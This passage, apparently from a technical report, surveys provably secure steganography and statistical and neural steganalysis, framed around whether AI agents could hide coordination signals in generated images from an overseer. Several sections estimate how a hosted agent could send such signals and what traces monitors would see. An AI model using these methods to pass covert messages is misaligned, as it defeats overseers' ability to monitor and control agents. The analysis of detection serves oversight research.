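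The original argument had a gap, as a small example shows. Suppose only three images exist: A, with probability ½, and B and C, with probability ¼ each. The sender keeps drawing images until one has the right label. The sender therefore never sends A if it has the wrong label and B or C has the right one, and always sends A if it is the only image with the right label. Averaged over the eight ways of labelling three images, the sender sends A about 42% of the time instead of 50%. A warden could notice this after a few hundred images.

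Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, report that other researchers found the flaw and that the full version of the paper contains a different construction. The new construction is secure for any distribution, but each bit has at least a one-in-four chance of arriving wrong, so the sender needs about five images per bit. Dedić and colleagues also revived the original idea, without the counter, and showed that the bias hardly matters when the images are unpredictable enough. If the most likely image has probability 2^(−h), and the sender hides w bits in each of l images, the warden's advantage is about l² × 2^(2w − h). For a thousand images with four bits in each, and h = 100, the advantage is about 2 in 10^22.

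### What drawing costs

To send w bits per image, the sender needs labels that are w bits long and must draw about 2^w images to find one with the right label. The total number of draws for a ten-byte coordination signal therefore depends heavily on how many images the sender is willing to use.

| Bits per image | Images sent | Images drawn, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 160 |
| 4 | 20 | 320 |
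| 8 | 10 | 2,560 |
| 16 | 5 | 327,680 |
| 80 | 1 | about 10^24 |

Dedić and colleagues proved that no scheme of this type can do much better. A sender that can only draw images needs at least about 2^w/(2e) draws per image, or 0.18 × 2^w, for the scheme to be close to perfectly reliable and secure. Such a sender cannot safely send an image it has not drawn, because an invented image may well be one that no honest sender would produce. It must therefore choose among the images it has drawn. Only a limited number of messages can correspond to sequences of images that turn up within a few draws, and counting these sequences shows that most messages need many more draws.

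Short signals therefore remain practical, but long messages in a single image do not. However, the bound applies only to a sender who knows nothing about the distribution except how unpredictable it is, and Dedić and colleagues point out that a sender who knows more can be much more efficient.

### Matching payloads to images

A generative model gives the sender that knowledge. A photographer can't calculate how likely a particular photograph of a street was, but some image models build a picture one value at a time and compute a probability for every possible next value before selecting one. The sender can use these probabilities to convert payload bits directly into a picture, without drawing and discarding samples.

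With the three images above, the sender first encrypts the payload so that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit is 0, the sender sends A. If it is 1, the sender chooses B or C with equal probability. The images keep their original probabilities, ½ for A and ¼ each for B and C, and the receiver gets one bit from every image. Encryption is essential because without it, a payload with 70% zeros would make A appear 70% of the time.

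*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a general theory. A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution that leaves each of them unchanged. In the example, it pairs encrypted bits with images so that the bits remain evenly split and the images keep their natural frequencies. The paper's first theorem is that an encoding method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from such a coupling. The proof is short because keeping the images' natural frequencies is the same as having a KL divergence of zero.

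Many couplings are possible, and they differ in how much the receiver learns. Write X for the encrypted bit, S for the image and H for entropy. The receiver learns, on average,

I = H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S)

bits per image. H(X) is 1 here, and perfect security fixes H(S) at 1.5, the entropy of the three images. Only the joint entropy H(X,S) is left to vary, so the payload is largest when the joint entropy is smallest. This is the second theorem: among perfectly secure methods, those with the highest payload are the ones that use a minimum-entropy coupling. All the methods in this table are perfectly secure.

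| How the sender chooses | Joint entropy | Bits received per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the bit and draws any image | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0: A or B equally; 1: A or C equally | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0: A; 1: B or C equally | 1.5 | 1 |

In the last method, the choice between B and C carries no information. The sender can convey more by coupling the images with blocks of two bits, so that 00 and 01 give A, 10 gives B and 11 gives C. B and C then convey two bits each and A conveys one, for an average of 1.5 bits per image, the most that the entropy of the images allows. But a receiver who sees A learns only the first bit, so a later image has to convey the second.

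Schroeder de Witt and colleagues do this on a large scale with an algorithm called iMEC. It divides the encrypted message into blocks and tracks what the receiver can already infer about each. For every new value in the picture, it takes the block the receiver is most uncertain about and couples it with the model's probabilities for that value. The receiver repeats the calculation and picks the most likely message at the end. Finding the exact minimum-entropy coupling is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, but fast approximations come within one bit of the minimum. These approximations don't change how often each image occurs, so they reduce the payload without making it detectable.

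Earlier perfectly secure methods covered only narrower families of sources, such as the limited-memory sources in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested iMEC on a language model, a speech model and an image model that makes 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures. Its measured divergence was about as small as computer arithmetic can represent, while three competing methods had divergences many orders of magnitude larger. iMEC also generally used more of the available entropy than those methods, so its stricter security did not seem to reduce the payload. However, *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that some bits arrive wrong and that the couplings take a lot of computation when each step has a large vocabulary.

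### Messages in a generator's noise

Most current interest is in diffusion models, which start from an array of random numbers and remove noise in steps until a picture emerges. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, starts from 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. With the usual deterministic methods, these numbers and the prompt determine the picture. Anyone with the model can also run the process backwards to recover the approximate starting numbers.

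*Rethinking Security of Diffusion-based Generative Steganography* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the process is exactly reversible, the KL divergence between stego and innocent pictures equals the divergence between their starting numbers. A scheme of this type is therefore perfectly secure only if it leaves the distribution of the starting numbers unchanged. The warden can look for traces in those numbers instead of the pixels, which is much easier because he knows what innocent numbers look like.

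In *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes*, Bauer, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) used this approach to break an earlier scheme by Kim and colleagues. In the version they rebuilt, the payload replaced the starting numbers with a few fixed values that had the right mean and spread. The pictures looked normal, and none of the image detectors they tried could identify them. Bauer and colleagues then ran the generator backwards and counted how many of the recovered numbers fell in each of ten ranges. A simple classifier used these counts to separate stego pictures from ordinary ones without error. They conclude that good pictures are not evidence of security. Their result applies only to the version they rebuilt. Zhu and colleagues tested another of Kim's variants that preserves the bell curve, and their detector was right only 52% of the time.

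Bauer and colleagues instead propose a scheme in which the sender and receiver use their key to generate the same 16,384 starting numbers. The sender flips the signs of some of them, as determined by the encrypted payload, and makes the picture from the result. Since a number and its negative, such as +0.8 and −0.8, are equally likely, flipping signs doesn't change the distribution. The receiver recovers the numbers from the picture and compares their signs with the originals to recover the encrypted payload. The proof assumes only that the numbers are independent and symmetric around zero, and that nobody can break the encryption.

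Recovering the message is the weak point, because running the generator backwards introduces errors. The sender therefore repeats each bit several times and skips numbers near zero, because errors easily change their signs. Bauer and colleagues ignored numbers between −0.3 and 0.3 and obtained the following results.

| Copies of each bit | Payload per image | Messages recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,565 bytes | 0% |
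| 4 | 391 bytes | 7% |
| 8 | 196 bytes | 94% |
| 16 | 98 bytes | 100% |

A message counts as recovered only if every bit is correct, because a single wrong bit makes the authentication check fail. Bauer and colleagues found that six copies delivered the most data, an expected 2,087 bits (261 bytes) per image. That is the full payload at this setting, so all ten messages they tried there must have arrived intact. In a later test with images saved as lossless PNG files, 91.5% of messages arrived, which lowers the expected figure to about 1,900 bits. This is still far more than drawing and discarding can deliver, since hiding 2,087 bits in one image that way would take around 10^628 draws.

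Four image detectors trained on this scheme's pictures, 10,000 with hidden messages and 10,000 without, scored between 49.7% and 50.6%, which is about chance. A classifier working on the recovered starting numbers also did no better than chance.

Zhu and colleagues compared nine schemes using a detector that computes ten statistics of the recovered numbers, such as their mean, variance and skewness. Its accuracy was at least 99.5% on four schemes that disturb the distribution, 86% on a fifth that makes smaller changes to the numbers, and between 50% and 52% on the four that preserve the distribution. The tests used only 200 pairs of pictures, too few to reveal an advantage of one or two percentage points over guessing. A warden could build on an advantage that small by examining thousands of pictures.

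They also argue that adjusting a scheme for more accurate recovery must make it easier to detect. This seems too strong as a general rule. When Bauer and colleagues repeat each bit more often, more messages are recovered and the distribution stays the same, but the payload shrinks. *ASIR*, which presents a newer scheme that also has a security proof, likewise describes the persistent trade-off as between capacity and robustness.

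Pulsar, the scheme underlying *Assemblage*, hides the payload at a later stage, in the random noise that some diffusion models add while they refine a picture. The sender and receiver first prepare the same intermediate state from their shared key. Pictures made from one state look alike whatever their payload, so the receiver can recognise the right picture among many others before trying to decode it. Jois and colleagues used four models, each making small pictures of a single subject, and discarded prepared states that would not decode.

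| Subject of the pictures | Usable preparations out of 30 | Mean payload per image | Images needed for 300 English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places of worship | 28 | 618 bytes | 4 |
| Celebrity faces | 29 | 418 bytes | 5 |
| Bedrooms | 26 | 376 bytes | 6 |
| Cats | 28 | 369 bytes | 13 |

The 300 words need so many cat pictures because the pictures' capacity varies a lot, and Jois and colleagues assumed a capacity well below the mean. They also generated about 50% more pictures as spares. With the best model, a laptop prepared and encoded the message in under 90 seconds and decoded it in under 30. Single pictures with payloads survived uploading and downloading on six of the eight live platforms tested.

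### What the proofs assume about the sender

All these schemes need a shared key, which is the only thing the warden lacks in the scheme by Bauer and colleagues. If he gets the key, he can recover the message and check its five-byte authentication tag. About one innocent picture in 10^12 would pass that check, or one in 10^9 if he also allows for the corrections the receiver may make. Both false-alarm rates are far lower than any statistical detector achieves.

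An overseer's chance of getting the key depends on where the agents keep it. An AI agent's operator can often read its instructions, memory and files. If copies of a model work out a key by reasoning alone, another copy can work it out too. *Assemblage* describes the need to agree on a key beforehand as an inherent limitation of most schemes for generated content. Methods that need only public keys exist in theory and for some generative models, but Jois and colleagues found none efficient enough for images. When the University of Oxford announced the work on minimum-entropy coupling, it warned that other evidence, such as a steganography app on a phone, can expose a user. For an agent, that evidence could be a decoding program in its working directory.

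The receiver in the diffusion schemes also needs the model. It has to use the same version, prompt and settings as the sender, or the recovered numbers will be wrong. When agents use a hosted image generator, usually neither the sender nor the receiver has a copy of the model. They could both run an open model instead, if they have the computing power and the overseer allows it.

Control over the random numbers is an even greater obstacle. The scheme by Bauer and colleagues sets the sign of thousands of starting numbers, and Pulsar controls noise inside the generation process. A service that takes a prompt and returns a picture allows neither. Some services may also accept a seed, the number from which a program generates all its random values. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2026) proposes a scheme that needs only a seed, not access to the model's probabilities.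 But a seed does not let the caller choose the starting numbers one by one. A 32-bit seed can produce at most 2^32 different pictures from a given prompt, so choosing among them can convey at most four bytes.

Rejection sampling suits the hosted agent much better. The agent can request several pictures with the same prompt and send one with the right label. It doesn't need the model itself or its probabilities, and the receiver needs only the key and the file. Hopper and colleagues stress that their proof assumes perfect, independent draws, which they worried a human sender might not manage. An image generator that uses fresh random numbers for every request comes close to meeting that assumption.

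To send a ten-byte signal at four bits per picture, an agent has to generate about 320 pictures and send 20 of them. Stable Diffusion took around 20 seconds per picture in the experiments by Bauer and colleagues, so generating all 320 would take just under two hours. An overseer who sees only the 20 sent pictures has no statistical trace to find, but one who can read the generator's log sees about 300 pictures that the agent made and never used. At one bit per picture, the agent discards only about half of what it generates, which an honest but selective agent might also do.

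The proofs also treat probabilities as exact, but computers round them, which has caused real flaws in text schemes. In one type of scheme, the possible next words are sorted into groups and the payload determines which group is used. *SparSamp* (2025) notes that this is perfectly secure only if the groups balance exactly. If two groups have natural probabilities of 50% each but are selected 51% and 49% of the time, the divergence is only 0.0002 per word, but it reaches 0.02 after 100 words and 2 after 10,000.

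*Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* identifies two flaws in the plain version of another method, which assigns each possible word an interval of numbers and uses the payload to choose a point. The interval boundaries do not match the words' probabilities exactly, and the method reuses randomness between steps, leaving a detectable bias. To fix this, the paper proposes shifting the point by a fresh random amount at every step.

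Image models that generate one value at a time can have the same problems. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so an error of 0.0002 in each would add up to a divergence of about 0.6 per picture. The theoretical lower bound on the warden's average error would then be 0.22. The sign-flipping scheme avoids this flaw because a computer can flip the sign of a number without rounding.

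Such a scheme is still easy to get wrong. Bauer and colleagues warn that if the sender set the signs directly from the repeated bits, instead of flipping random signs, the number of positive values would always be a multiple of the number of copies. Anyone who recovered the numbers accurately enough could test for that. Reusing a key and counter would be another mistake, because two pictures would then start from numbers that differ only in some of their signs. Patterns in how the numbers vary together exposed another scheme in 2025, but most of the ten statistics that Zhu and colleagues use ignore such patterns. An accuracy near 50% therefore shows only that these ten statistics find nothing.

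### What they assume about the channel and the pictures

Altering the picture in transit does not make the hidden message easier to detect, but it may stop the receiver from reading it. When Bauer and colleagues saved pictures as JPEG files at the default quality, only 36% of messages survived, and cropping the picture from 512 to 509 pixels on each side left about 3%. Pulsar does not survive lossy compression, which is why *Assemblage* failed on WeChat and Rednote. It worked on some other platforms only when the receiver downloaded the original file instead of the compressed preview. Rejection sampling is at least as fragile if the label depends on the exact file, because changing one pixel gives the picture a new random label. Pictures arrive unaltered when a hosted agent passes the original file straight to another agent, but not when they pass through a service that recompresses them.

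The remaining assumption is that innocent senders would send generated pictures too. Bauer and colleagues argue that synthetic images are now so common online that the warden learns nothing about a payload by recognising one. Zhu and colleagues tested a weaker version of this assumption by using photographs for half of the covers. Detectors that had done no better than chance on the distribution-preserving schemes then reached accuracies of up to 74%. They had learned to recognise generated pictures rather than payloads. A program that flagged every generated picture would reach 75%, because it would be right about all the stego images and photographs and wrong only about the generated covers.

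The usefulness of such a detector depends on the traffic. If agents exchange only screenshots, a generated picture of a church is suspicious whatever its starting numbers, so the proof doesn't help the sender. Where generated pictures are normal, the detector also flags every one that has no hidden message. A picture's subject can also raise suspicion, because the proofs compare only pictures made from the same prompt. Jois and colleagues warn that a picture that doesn't fit the customs of a forum, or an account with no history there, could draw attention. An agent whose job is to order illustrations from a hosted generator is less likely to stand out, provided it requests the kind of picture the job requires.

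## Experiments with statistical detectors

Most programs that hide messages in images come with no proof of security. They change the pixels of an existing picture, and from 1999 onwards researchers built statistical detectors that exposed one such program after another. Designers adapted their hiding methods to each new detector. Neural networks now outperform these detectors, so the older error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the older detectors would still catch an agent that hid a long message in the simplest way.

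### The chi-square test

Overwriting the last bits of pixels evens out the number of pixels within each pair of grey levels that differ only in the last bit, such as 142 and 143. Westfeld and Pfitzmann (2000) turned this effect into a test in *Attacks on Steganographic Systems*.

Suppose a cover has 300 pixels at level 142 and 180 at level 143. Embedding moves pixels between the two levels, but the total stays at 480, so a payload that fills the image should leave about 240 at each. The warden can work out this figure from the stego image alone. He then measures how far the count for level 142 is from it. For the cover, the result is

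(300 − 240)² / 240 = 15.

After full embedding, the count is typically within about 11 of 240, and the term averages only 0.5.

The warden adds up the terms for all 128 pairs of grey levels and calculates the probability that a value drawn from a chi-square distribution with a mean of 127 is at least as large as the sum. If every pair were like this one, the sum would be 1,920 for the cover and about 64 for the full stego image, so the probability would be practically 0 for the cover and practically 1 for the stego image. The warden flags an image when the probability is high, because few photographs have such evenly matched pairs.

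The test works well when a program fills the pixels in order from the top. The warden can apply it to a growing part of the image, and the probability stays near 1 until he passes the end of the payload. He can therefore also estimate the payload's length.

A payload scattered over the whole image is much harder to detect. *IDC Lecture 15* (Pak, 2013) gives the expected counts when the sender uses only a share q of the pixels. Half of the used pixels already have the right last bit, so each pixel changes with probability q/2. In the example, the expected count for level 142 is 300 − 60q, and the term is about 15(1 − q)².

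| Share of pixels used | Expected count at 142 | Expected count at 143 | Test term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 180 | 15 |
| 10% | 294 | 186 | 12.2 |
| 50% | 270 | 210 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 246 | 234 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 240 | 240 | 0 |

With 128 such pairs, the test flags an image only when the payload uses about 80% of the pixels. At 10%, the counts are 294 and 186. Many innocent photographs could have the same counts, and the warden doesn't know what the counts were before the message was embedded.

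Westfeld later improved the test in *Detecting Low Embedding Rates* by combining grey levels in other ways. One version detected messages of about 0.2 bits per pixel in colour images, roughly 7% of what the last bits of the three colour values can hold.

### Estimating the length of a scattered payload

*Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images* (Fridrich, Goljan and Du, 2001) describes a test that detects scattered payloads and estimates their length. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, and the test uses this similarity, which the chi-square test ignores.

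The detector divides the image into small groups of pixels, such as four in a row. It measures the roughness of each group by adding up the differences between neighbours, then measures it again after applying each of two flips to some of the pixels. The ordinary flip swaps pixel value 140 with 141 and 142 with 143, as embedding does. The shifted flip swaps 141 with 142 and 143 with 144, which embedding never does. A group is regular if a flip makes it rougher and singular if a flip makes it smoother, which is why the method is called RS analysis.

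The first four of the eight pixels that carried the letter H show what happens. The detector flips only the middle two.

| | Pixels | Roughness | After the ordinary flip | After the shifted flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 142, 142, 141, 140 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Stego | 142, 143, 140, 140 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

In the cover image, the group is regular under both flips. In the stego image, the ordinary flip happens to undo the embedding, so the group becomes smoother and counts as singular. The shifted flip moves the same pixels further from their original values.

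Over a whole photograph without a payload, both flips mostly add noise, so regular groups outnumber singular ones by about the same margin for each flip. As the payload grows, the margin for the shifted flip grows, while the margin for the ordinary flip shrinks and reaches zero when the payload fills the image. The gap between the two margins shows whether there is a payload and roughly how long it is.

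To calculate the length, the detector also flips every last bit in the image and measures both margins again. Let d₀ be the margin for the ordinary flip and s₀ the margin for the shifted flip, both as shares of all groups, and let d₁ and s₁ be the same margins after every last bit has changed. The detector solves

2(d₁ + d₀)x² + (s₀ − s₁ − d₁ − 3d₀)x + d₀ − s₀ = 0

and takes the solution closer to zero. The share of pixels that carry payload is then p = x/(x − ½). With d₀ = d₁ = 0.192, s₀ = 0.32 and s₁ = 0.48, for example, x is −0.125 and p is 0.2, so the payload uses a fifth of the pixels.

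The formula assumes that the two margins are equal in a cover and that, as more bits change, the margin for the shifted flip follows a straight line and the margin for the ordinary flip follows a parabola. Fridrich and colleagues checked these assumptions on a large collection of images but had no theoretical explanation for the curves' shapes.

The detector was tested on three programs then available for download, Steganos, S-Tools and Hide4PGP. In a colour photograph of 1,024 by 744 pixels, a payload that used 5% of the least significant bits should have changed about 2.5% of them. The detector's estimates ranged from 2.4% to 2.9% across the programs and colour channels. Its estimates were less accurate for a smaller scanned photograph. It estimated that about 2.5% of the bits had been changed in the original, which contained no message, and between 10.3% and 13.8% in versions with hidden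 messages, where the true figure was about 10%.

Such errors on covers limit what the method can detect. Across 331 greyscale covers, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5%. Fridrich and colleagues concluded that the method cannot detect payloads below 0.005 bits per pixel. In a picture of a million pixels, that is 625 bytes, more than sixty times the length of a ten-byte coordination signal. The limit would be higher for an overseer who can tolerate only one false alarm in a thousand, because the threshold would have to be about three standard deviations above zero, or 1.5%.

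The paper also advises senders against using computer art, images with few colours and images that contain fonts. Charts and screenshots are often all of these. Pictures that were once JPEG files are poor covers too, even after conversion to plain pixels. JPEG's coarse rounding allows only certain combinations of pixel values in each block, so changing a single pixel can create a block that no JPEG file would produce. Fridrich and colleagues had shown earlier that a warden can detect very small changes this way.

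### From single counts to many features

Both tests work because overwriting a last bit can turn 140 into 141 but never into 139. LSB matching removes this pattern by adding or subtracting one at random when the last bit is wrong, so 140 becomes either 139 or 141. The receiver reads the last bits as before, but the pairs of grey levels no longer even out.

*Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images* describes LSB matching as much harder to detect than overwriting the least significant bits. Ker's detectors counted pairs of neighbouring grey levels and used a shrunken copy of the image to estimate what it looked like before the message was hidden. They were far more reliable than earlier detectors, but Ker built them by hand for a single hiding method.

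A more general approach computes many statistics, called features, and trains a classifier to find the combination that separates covers from stego images. Most features describe the image's noise, because visible content differs between images far more than embedding changes any one of them. To isolate the noise, the detector predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the error, called the noise residual.

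In the simplest version, the prediction is that each pixel equals the one before it. The eight pixels used for the letter H then have these residuals:

- before embedding: 0, −1, −1, −1, 2, 4, 1
- after embedding: 1, −3, 0, −1, 1, 4, 2

The detector usually limits residuals to a small range, for example −2 to 2, and counts how often each short run of residuals occurs in the image. With five possible values per residual, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible runs of four, and so 625 co-occurrence counts. Embedding a message can change a run from (0, −1, −1, −1) to (1, −2, 0, −1). A single run is not evidence of a hidden message, but over hundreds of thousands of pixels, embedding makes smooth runs rarer and uneven runs more common.

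The number of features grew quickly. DDE Lab's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), a collection of software from Fridrich's laboratory at Binghamton University, includes SPAM, a set of 686 features of this kind that was published in 2010. That same year, two of SPAM's creators presented a hiding method designed to resist such features.

### HUGO and the BOSS contest

*Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography* (Pevný, Filler and Bas, 2010) introduced HUGO, one of the first practical methods to base its measure of detectability on the detectors themselves. HUGO scores each possible pixel change by how much it would disturb statistics like those in SPAM, then finds a set of changes that carries the payload with nearly the lowest total score. Codes like the one that hides three bits with at most one change in seven pixels let it choose between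 different sets of changes that carry the same payload.

HUGO can take more than ten million statistics into account. A detector could hardly use that many, because it has to learn from examples what values each one takes in covers and in stego images. The sender has the cover and only needs to keep the statistics close to their original values. On one collection of images, HUGO could hide a message seven times as long as LSB matching could at the same level of security.

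The three researchers then invited others to break it in a contest called BOSS, which ran from 2010 to January 2011. *Break Our Steganographic System* (Bas, Filler and Pevný, 2011) describes how they organised it. Contestants received the embedding program and about 9,000 greyscale photographs, each 512 by 512 pixels, from which they could make as many stego images as they wanted. They had to sort 1,000 further images into covers and stego images. About half carried a payload of 0.4 bits per pixel, or roughly 13,100 bytes each.

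Fridrich's team won with an accuracy of 80.3%, misclassifying 197 of the 1,000 images. This broke HUGO by academic standards, but if the detector was equally likely to be wrong about images with and without hidden messages, it would flag about 1,700 screenshots a day from an agent that sends one with no hidden message every ten seconds.

The contest was also harder than a normal laboratory test because some of the test images came from a camera that was missing from the training collection. Bas and colleagues list this as one of the contestants' main difficulties. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy cover-source mismatch. An overseer of AI agents would face it all the time because the agents' images come from many different programs and websites.

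*Steganalysis of content-adaptive steganography in spatial domain* (Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues, 2011) explains the winning team's attack on HUGO. HUGO makes its changes in textured or noisy areas, which are hard to model, so the team looked for features that could still detect changes there. HUGO's rules for choosing where to make changes are public, so a warden can apply them too.

### Rich models and ensemble classifiers

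The search for better features led to the spatial rich model, which Fridrich and Kodovský (2012) presented in *Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images*. They predicted pixels with many different filters and used the prediction errors, or residuals, from all of them instead of searching for the single best residual. Some filters compare several predictions and keep the smallest or largest error. The features are counts of runs of residuals for each filter, and the full model has 34,671 of them in 106 groups. A change that is hard to detect with one filter, perhaps because it lies on an edge, may be easier to detect with another.

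The usual classifier of the time, the support vector machine, could not handle so many features. Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub replaced it with an ensemble of many small classifiers, each trained on a random selection of the features and a random sample of the training images. Each one separates covers from stego images with a linear boundary, and the ensemble classifies an image by majority vote. Testing each small classifier on the images left out of its training sample gives an estimate of the error without a separate test set.

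According to DDE Lab's notes on the software, the ensemble's main advantage is speed. It was about as accurate as a linear support vector machine and sometimes slightly less accurate than a more complex one. But because it trained quickly, researchers could use more images and more features to build a detector for a new hiding method, and this improved accuracy more than a better classifier would have.

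Detectors of this type can also estimate a payload's length. DDE Lab's *Quantitative steganalysis using rich models* reports that its estimator was more accurate than earlier ones on five hiding methods, including HUGO and simple overwriting of the least significant bits. RS analysis works only for such overwriting.

Most of these experiments used greyscale photographs, although agents mainly exchange colour images. *Rich model for Steganalysis of color images* (Goljan, Fridrich and Cogranne, 2014) added features that compare the colour channels. These features improved detection of adaptive methods much more than detection of LSB matching, because an adaptive method applied separately to red, green and blue tends to change the same pixels in all three. Greyscale results may therefore make such methods seem harder to detect than they are in colour images, at least until people hiding messages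 adjust to these features.

### Costs for changing a pixel

Hiders next defined penalties for image changes without copying any particular detector, since a warden can measure statistics that detector doesn't use. HUGO had a weakness of this sort, which its users later had to fix by changing a setting.

Holub, Fridrich and Denemark (2014), in *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain*, proposed S-UNIWARD, which measures how predictable the picture is around each pixel. Three filters look for fine detail in the horizontal, vertical and diagonal directions. The cost of a change is the sum of the relative changes in the filters' outputs,

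cost = Σ |change in output| / (σ + |original output|),

where σ is a constant that they set to 1.

Suppose for simplicity that changing a pixel shifts one output in each direction by 1. In a clear sky the original outputs are all 0, so the distortion is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. In gravel they might all be 19, which gives a distortion of 3/20 = 0.15. On the clean edge of a building, one output is 19 and the other two are 0, so the distortion is 2.05. This is almost as high as in the sky because a detector can predict the pixels along the edge. The changes therefore go into the gravel, where the distortion is lowest.

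The constant σ had a surprisingly large effect. In an earlier version it was nearly zero, which made the costs so sensitive to the picture that likely and unlikely places for changes alternated in narrow bands. The rich model, with 34,671 features, did not capture this pattern. Holub and colleagues detected it with only 63 features by comparing pixels S-UNIWARD was likely to change with pixels it was likely to leave alone.

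They found a similar fault in several methods that hide a payload while saving a photograph as a JPEG file. Those methods treat a change as causing no distortion when a coefficient lies exactly halfway between two whole numbers, so they concentrate their changes in four of the 64 coefficients in each block. As a result, at high JPEG quality, the detectors' average error stayed at about 0.25 to 0.30 for small and medium payloads, instead of approaching 0.5 as the payload shrank.

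Sedighi, Cogranne and Fridrich (2016), in *Content-Adaptive Steganography by Minimizing Statistical Detectability*, replaced such hand-made costs with a calculation. Their method, MiPOD, estimates how noisy the picture is around each pixel and assumes the noise follows a bell curve. It then distributes the changes to make them as hard as possible to detect, even for the best possible detector under this model. A pixel's Fisher information falls with the fourth power of the noise's standard deviation, so at the same change rate, a pixel with twice the noise gives the warden a sixteenth as much evidence. MiPOD performed about as well as the best cost-based methods of its time, which suggests that their designers had come close to this result by trial and error.

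### How well the detectors did

Holub and colleagues tested their method, S-UNIWARD, on 10,000 greyscale photographs from eight cameras, an extended version of the BOSS collection. S-UNIWARD was clearly harder to detect than HUGO and about as hard to detect as WOW, an earlier method that uses similar filters. LSB matching did badly at every embedding rate.

A warden who knows the embedding method can try to exploit its tendency to change pixels in textured areas. *Selection-Channel-Aware Rich Model for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (Denemark, Sedighi and colleagues, 2014) does this with maxSRM, a version of the rich model that estimates from the suspect image how likely the sender was to change each pixel and gives more weight to residuals from the likely places. The approximate average errors on the same collection were as follows.

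| Embedding rate (bits per pixel) | Payload per image | S-UNIWARD, rich model | WOW, rich model | WOW, maxSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,638 bytes | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 3,277 bytes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 6,554 bytes | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 13,107 bytes | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Knowing where changes were likely helped detectors a great deal against WOW, which concentrates its changes in relatively few places, but helped less against methods that spread them more evenly. An adaptive sender therefore has to balance the risk of changing smooth areas, where changes are easy to detect, against the risk of packing changes into the roughest areas, where a detector can easily predict them.

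The detectors still could not reliably find short payloads. At 0.05 bits per pixel, the standard rich model did only slightly better than guessing, and a ten-byte signal in the same image would have an embedding rate about 160 times lower.

These experiments were designed to compare hiding methods, and they work well for that. The detector trains on stego images made with the same method and at the same embedding rate as those in the test set. The training and test covers come from the same cameras, and exactly half of the test images carry a payload. Holub and colleagues call this setup "artificial" and say it doesn't correspond to real-life use. An overseer of AI agents would know neither the method nor the embedding rate, and stego images would probably be rare.

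An overseer's average error would therefore probably be higher than 0.20. The best possible detector would have a lower error, because the 0.20 figure depends on features that people had thought of by 2012. Later results confirmed that better detectors were possible. *Deep Residual Network for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (Boroumand, Chen and Fridrich, 2019) states that neural networks were by then firmly established as superior to classifiers based on rich models. The paper's own network, SRNet, learns its filters from the training images instead of using hand-made ones.

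*Pytorch implementation of SRNet*, an independent version of the software, reports an accuracy of 89.43% on S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bits per pixel and gives the SRNet paper's figure as 89.77%. Both correspond to an average error of about 0.10, half the rich model's, although the comparison with the rich model is rough because the test images differ.

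## Experiments with learned detectors

A neural network can find payloads that hand-made features miss, because it learns from examples which traces to look for. In recent tests, the best networks caught nearly every stego image when they had trained on the same covers and hiding method, but often caught almost none when either was new.

### Keeping the noise

An image classifier identifies what a picture shows, such as a cat, by passing the picture through a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the previous layer, and training sets the numbers in those filters. Most classifiers also use pooling, which replaces each small block of values with a single value, such as their average. Pooling reduces computation and does little harm, because a cat is still recognisable in a smaller, smoother picture.

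Early pooling erases or weakens the traces that a steganalysis network needs to detect. If embedding raises one of four neighbouring pixels by one grey level and lowers another by the same amount, the average of the four does not change. If only one pixel changes, the average moves by a quarter of a level, far less than the natural variation in a patch of fur. The network therefore has to suppress the picture's content and delay pooling until it has detected the traces.

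Early designers put a fixed filter in front of the network to suppress the image content. The filter described in *Emergence Deep Learning en “stega”* (Chaumont, 2018) multiplies each pixel by −12, its four nearest neighbours by 8, the four diagonal neighbours by −6 and the pixels further out by smaller numbers, then adds the results and divides by 12. The 25 weights sum to zero, so a clear sky gives 0 everywhere, however bright it is. If embedding raises one pixel in that sky by one level, the output becomes −1 at that pixel and 0.67 at its four nearest neighbours. Filters that respond to such fine differences and ignore smooth areas are called high-pass filters.

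According to Chaumont, networks learn more slowly or not at all without this filter. A network that Qian and colleagues published in 2015 used the filter but was still 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate than the rich model with its ensemble of small classifiers.

Xu, Wu and Shi used existing knowledge of steganalysis to design XuNet, which they presented in *Structural design of convolutional neural networks for steganalysis* (2016). The network takes the absolute values of the first layer's outputs, because embedding moves pixels up about as often as down and the sign reveals little. It then limits the values to a narrow range so that a strong edge doesn't obscure the small differences around it. Older detectors limited their residuals for the same reason. Some of XuNet's filters combine the outputs of earlier filters at a single point, without using the surrounding points. This makes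 the network less powerful but less likely to memorise its training images.

*Green Steganalyzer* (2023) notes that SRNet has no preset high-pass filter and has to learn one during training. To make this possible, its first eight layers do no pooling, which makes the network large and computationally demanding. SRNet remains a standard benchmark, and *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to evaluate new hiding methods.

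### The ALASKA contests

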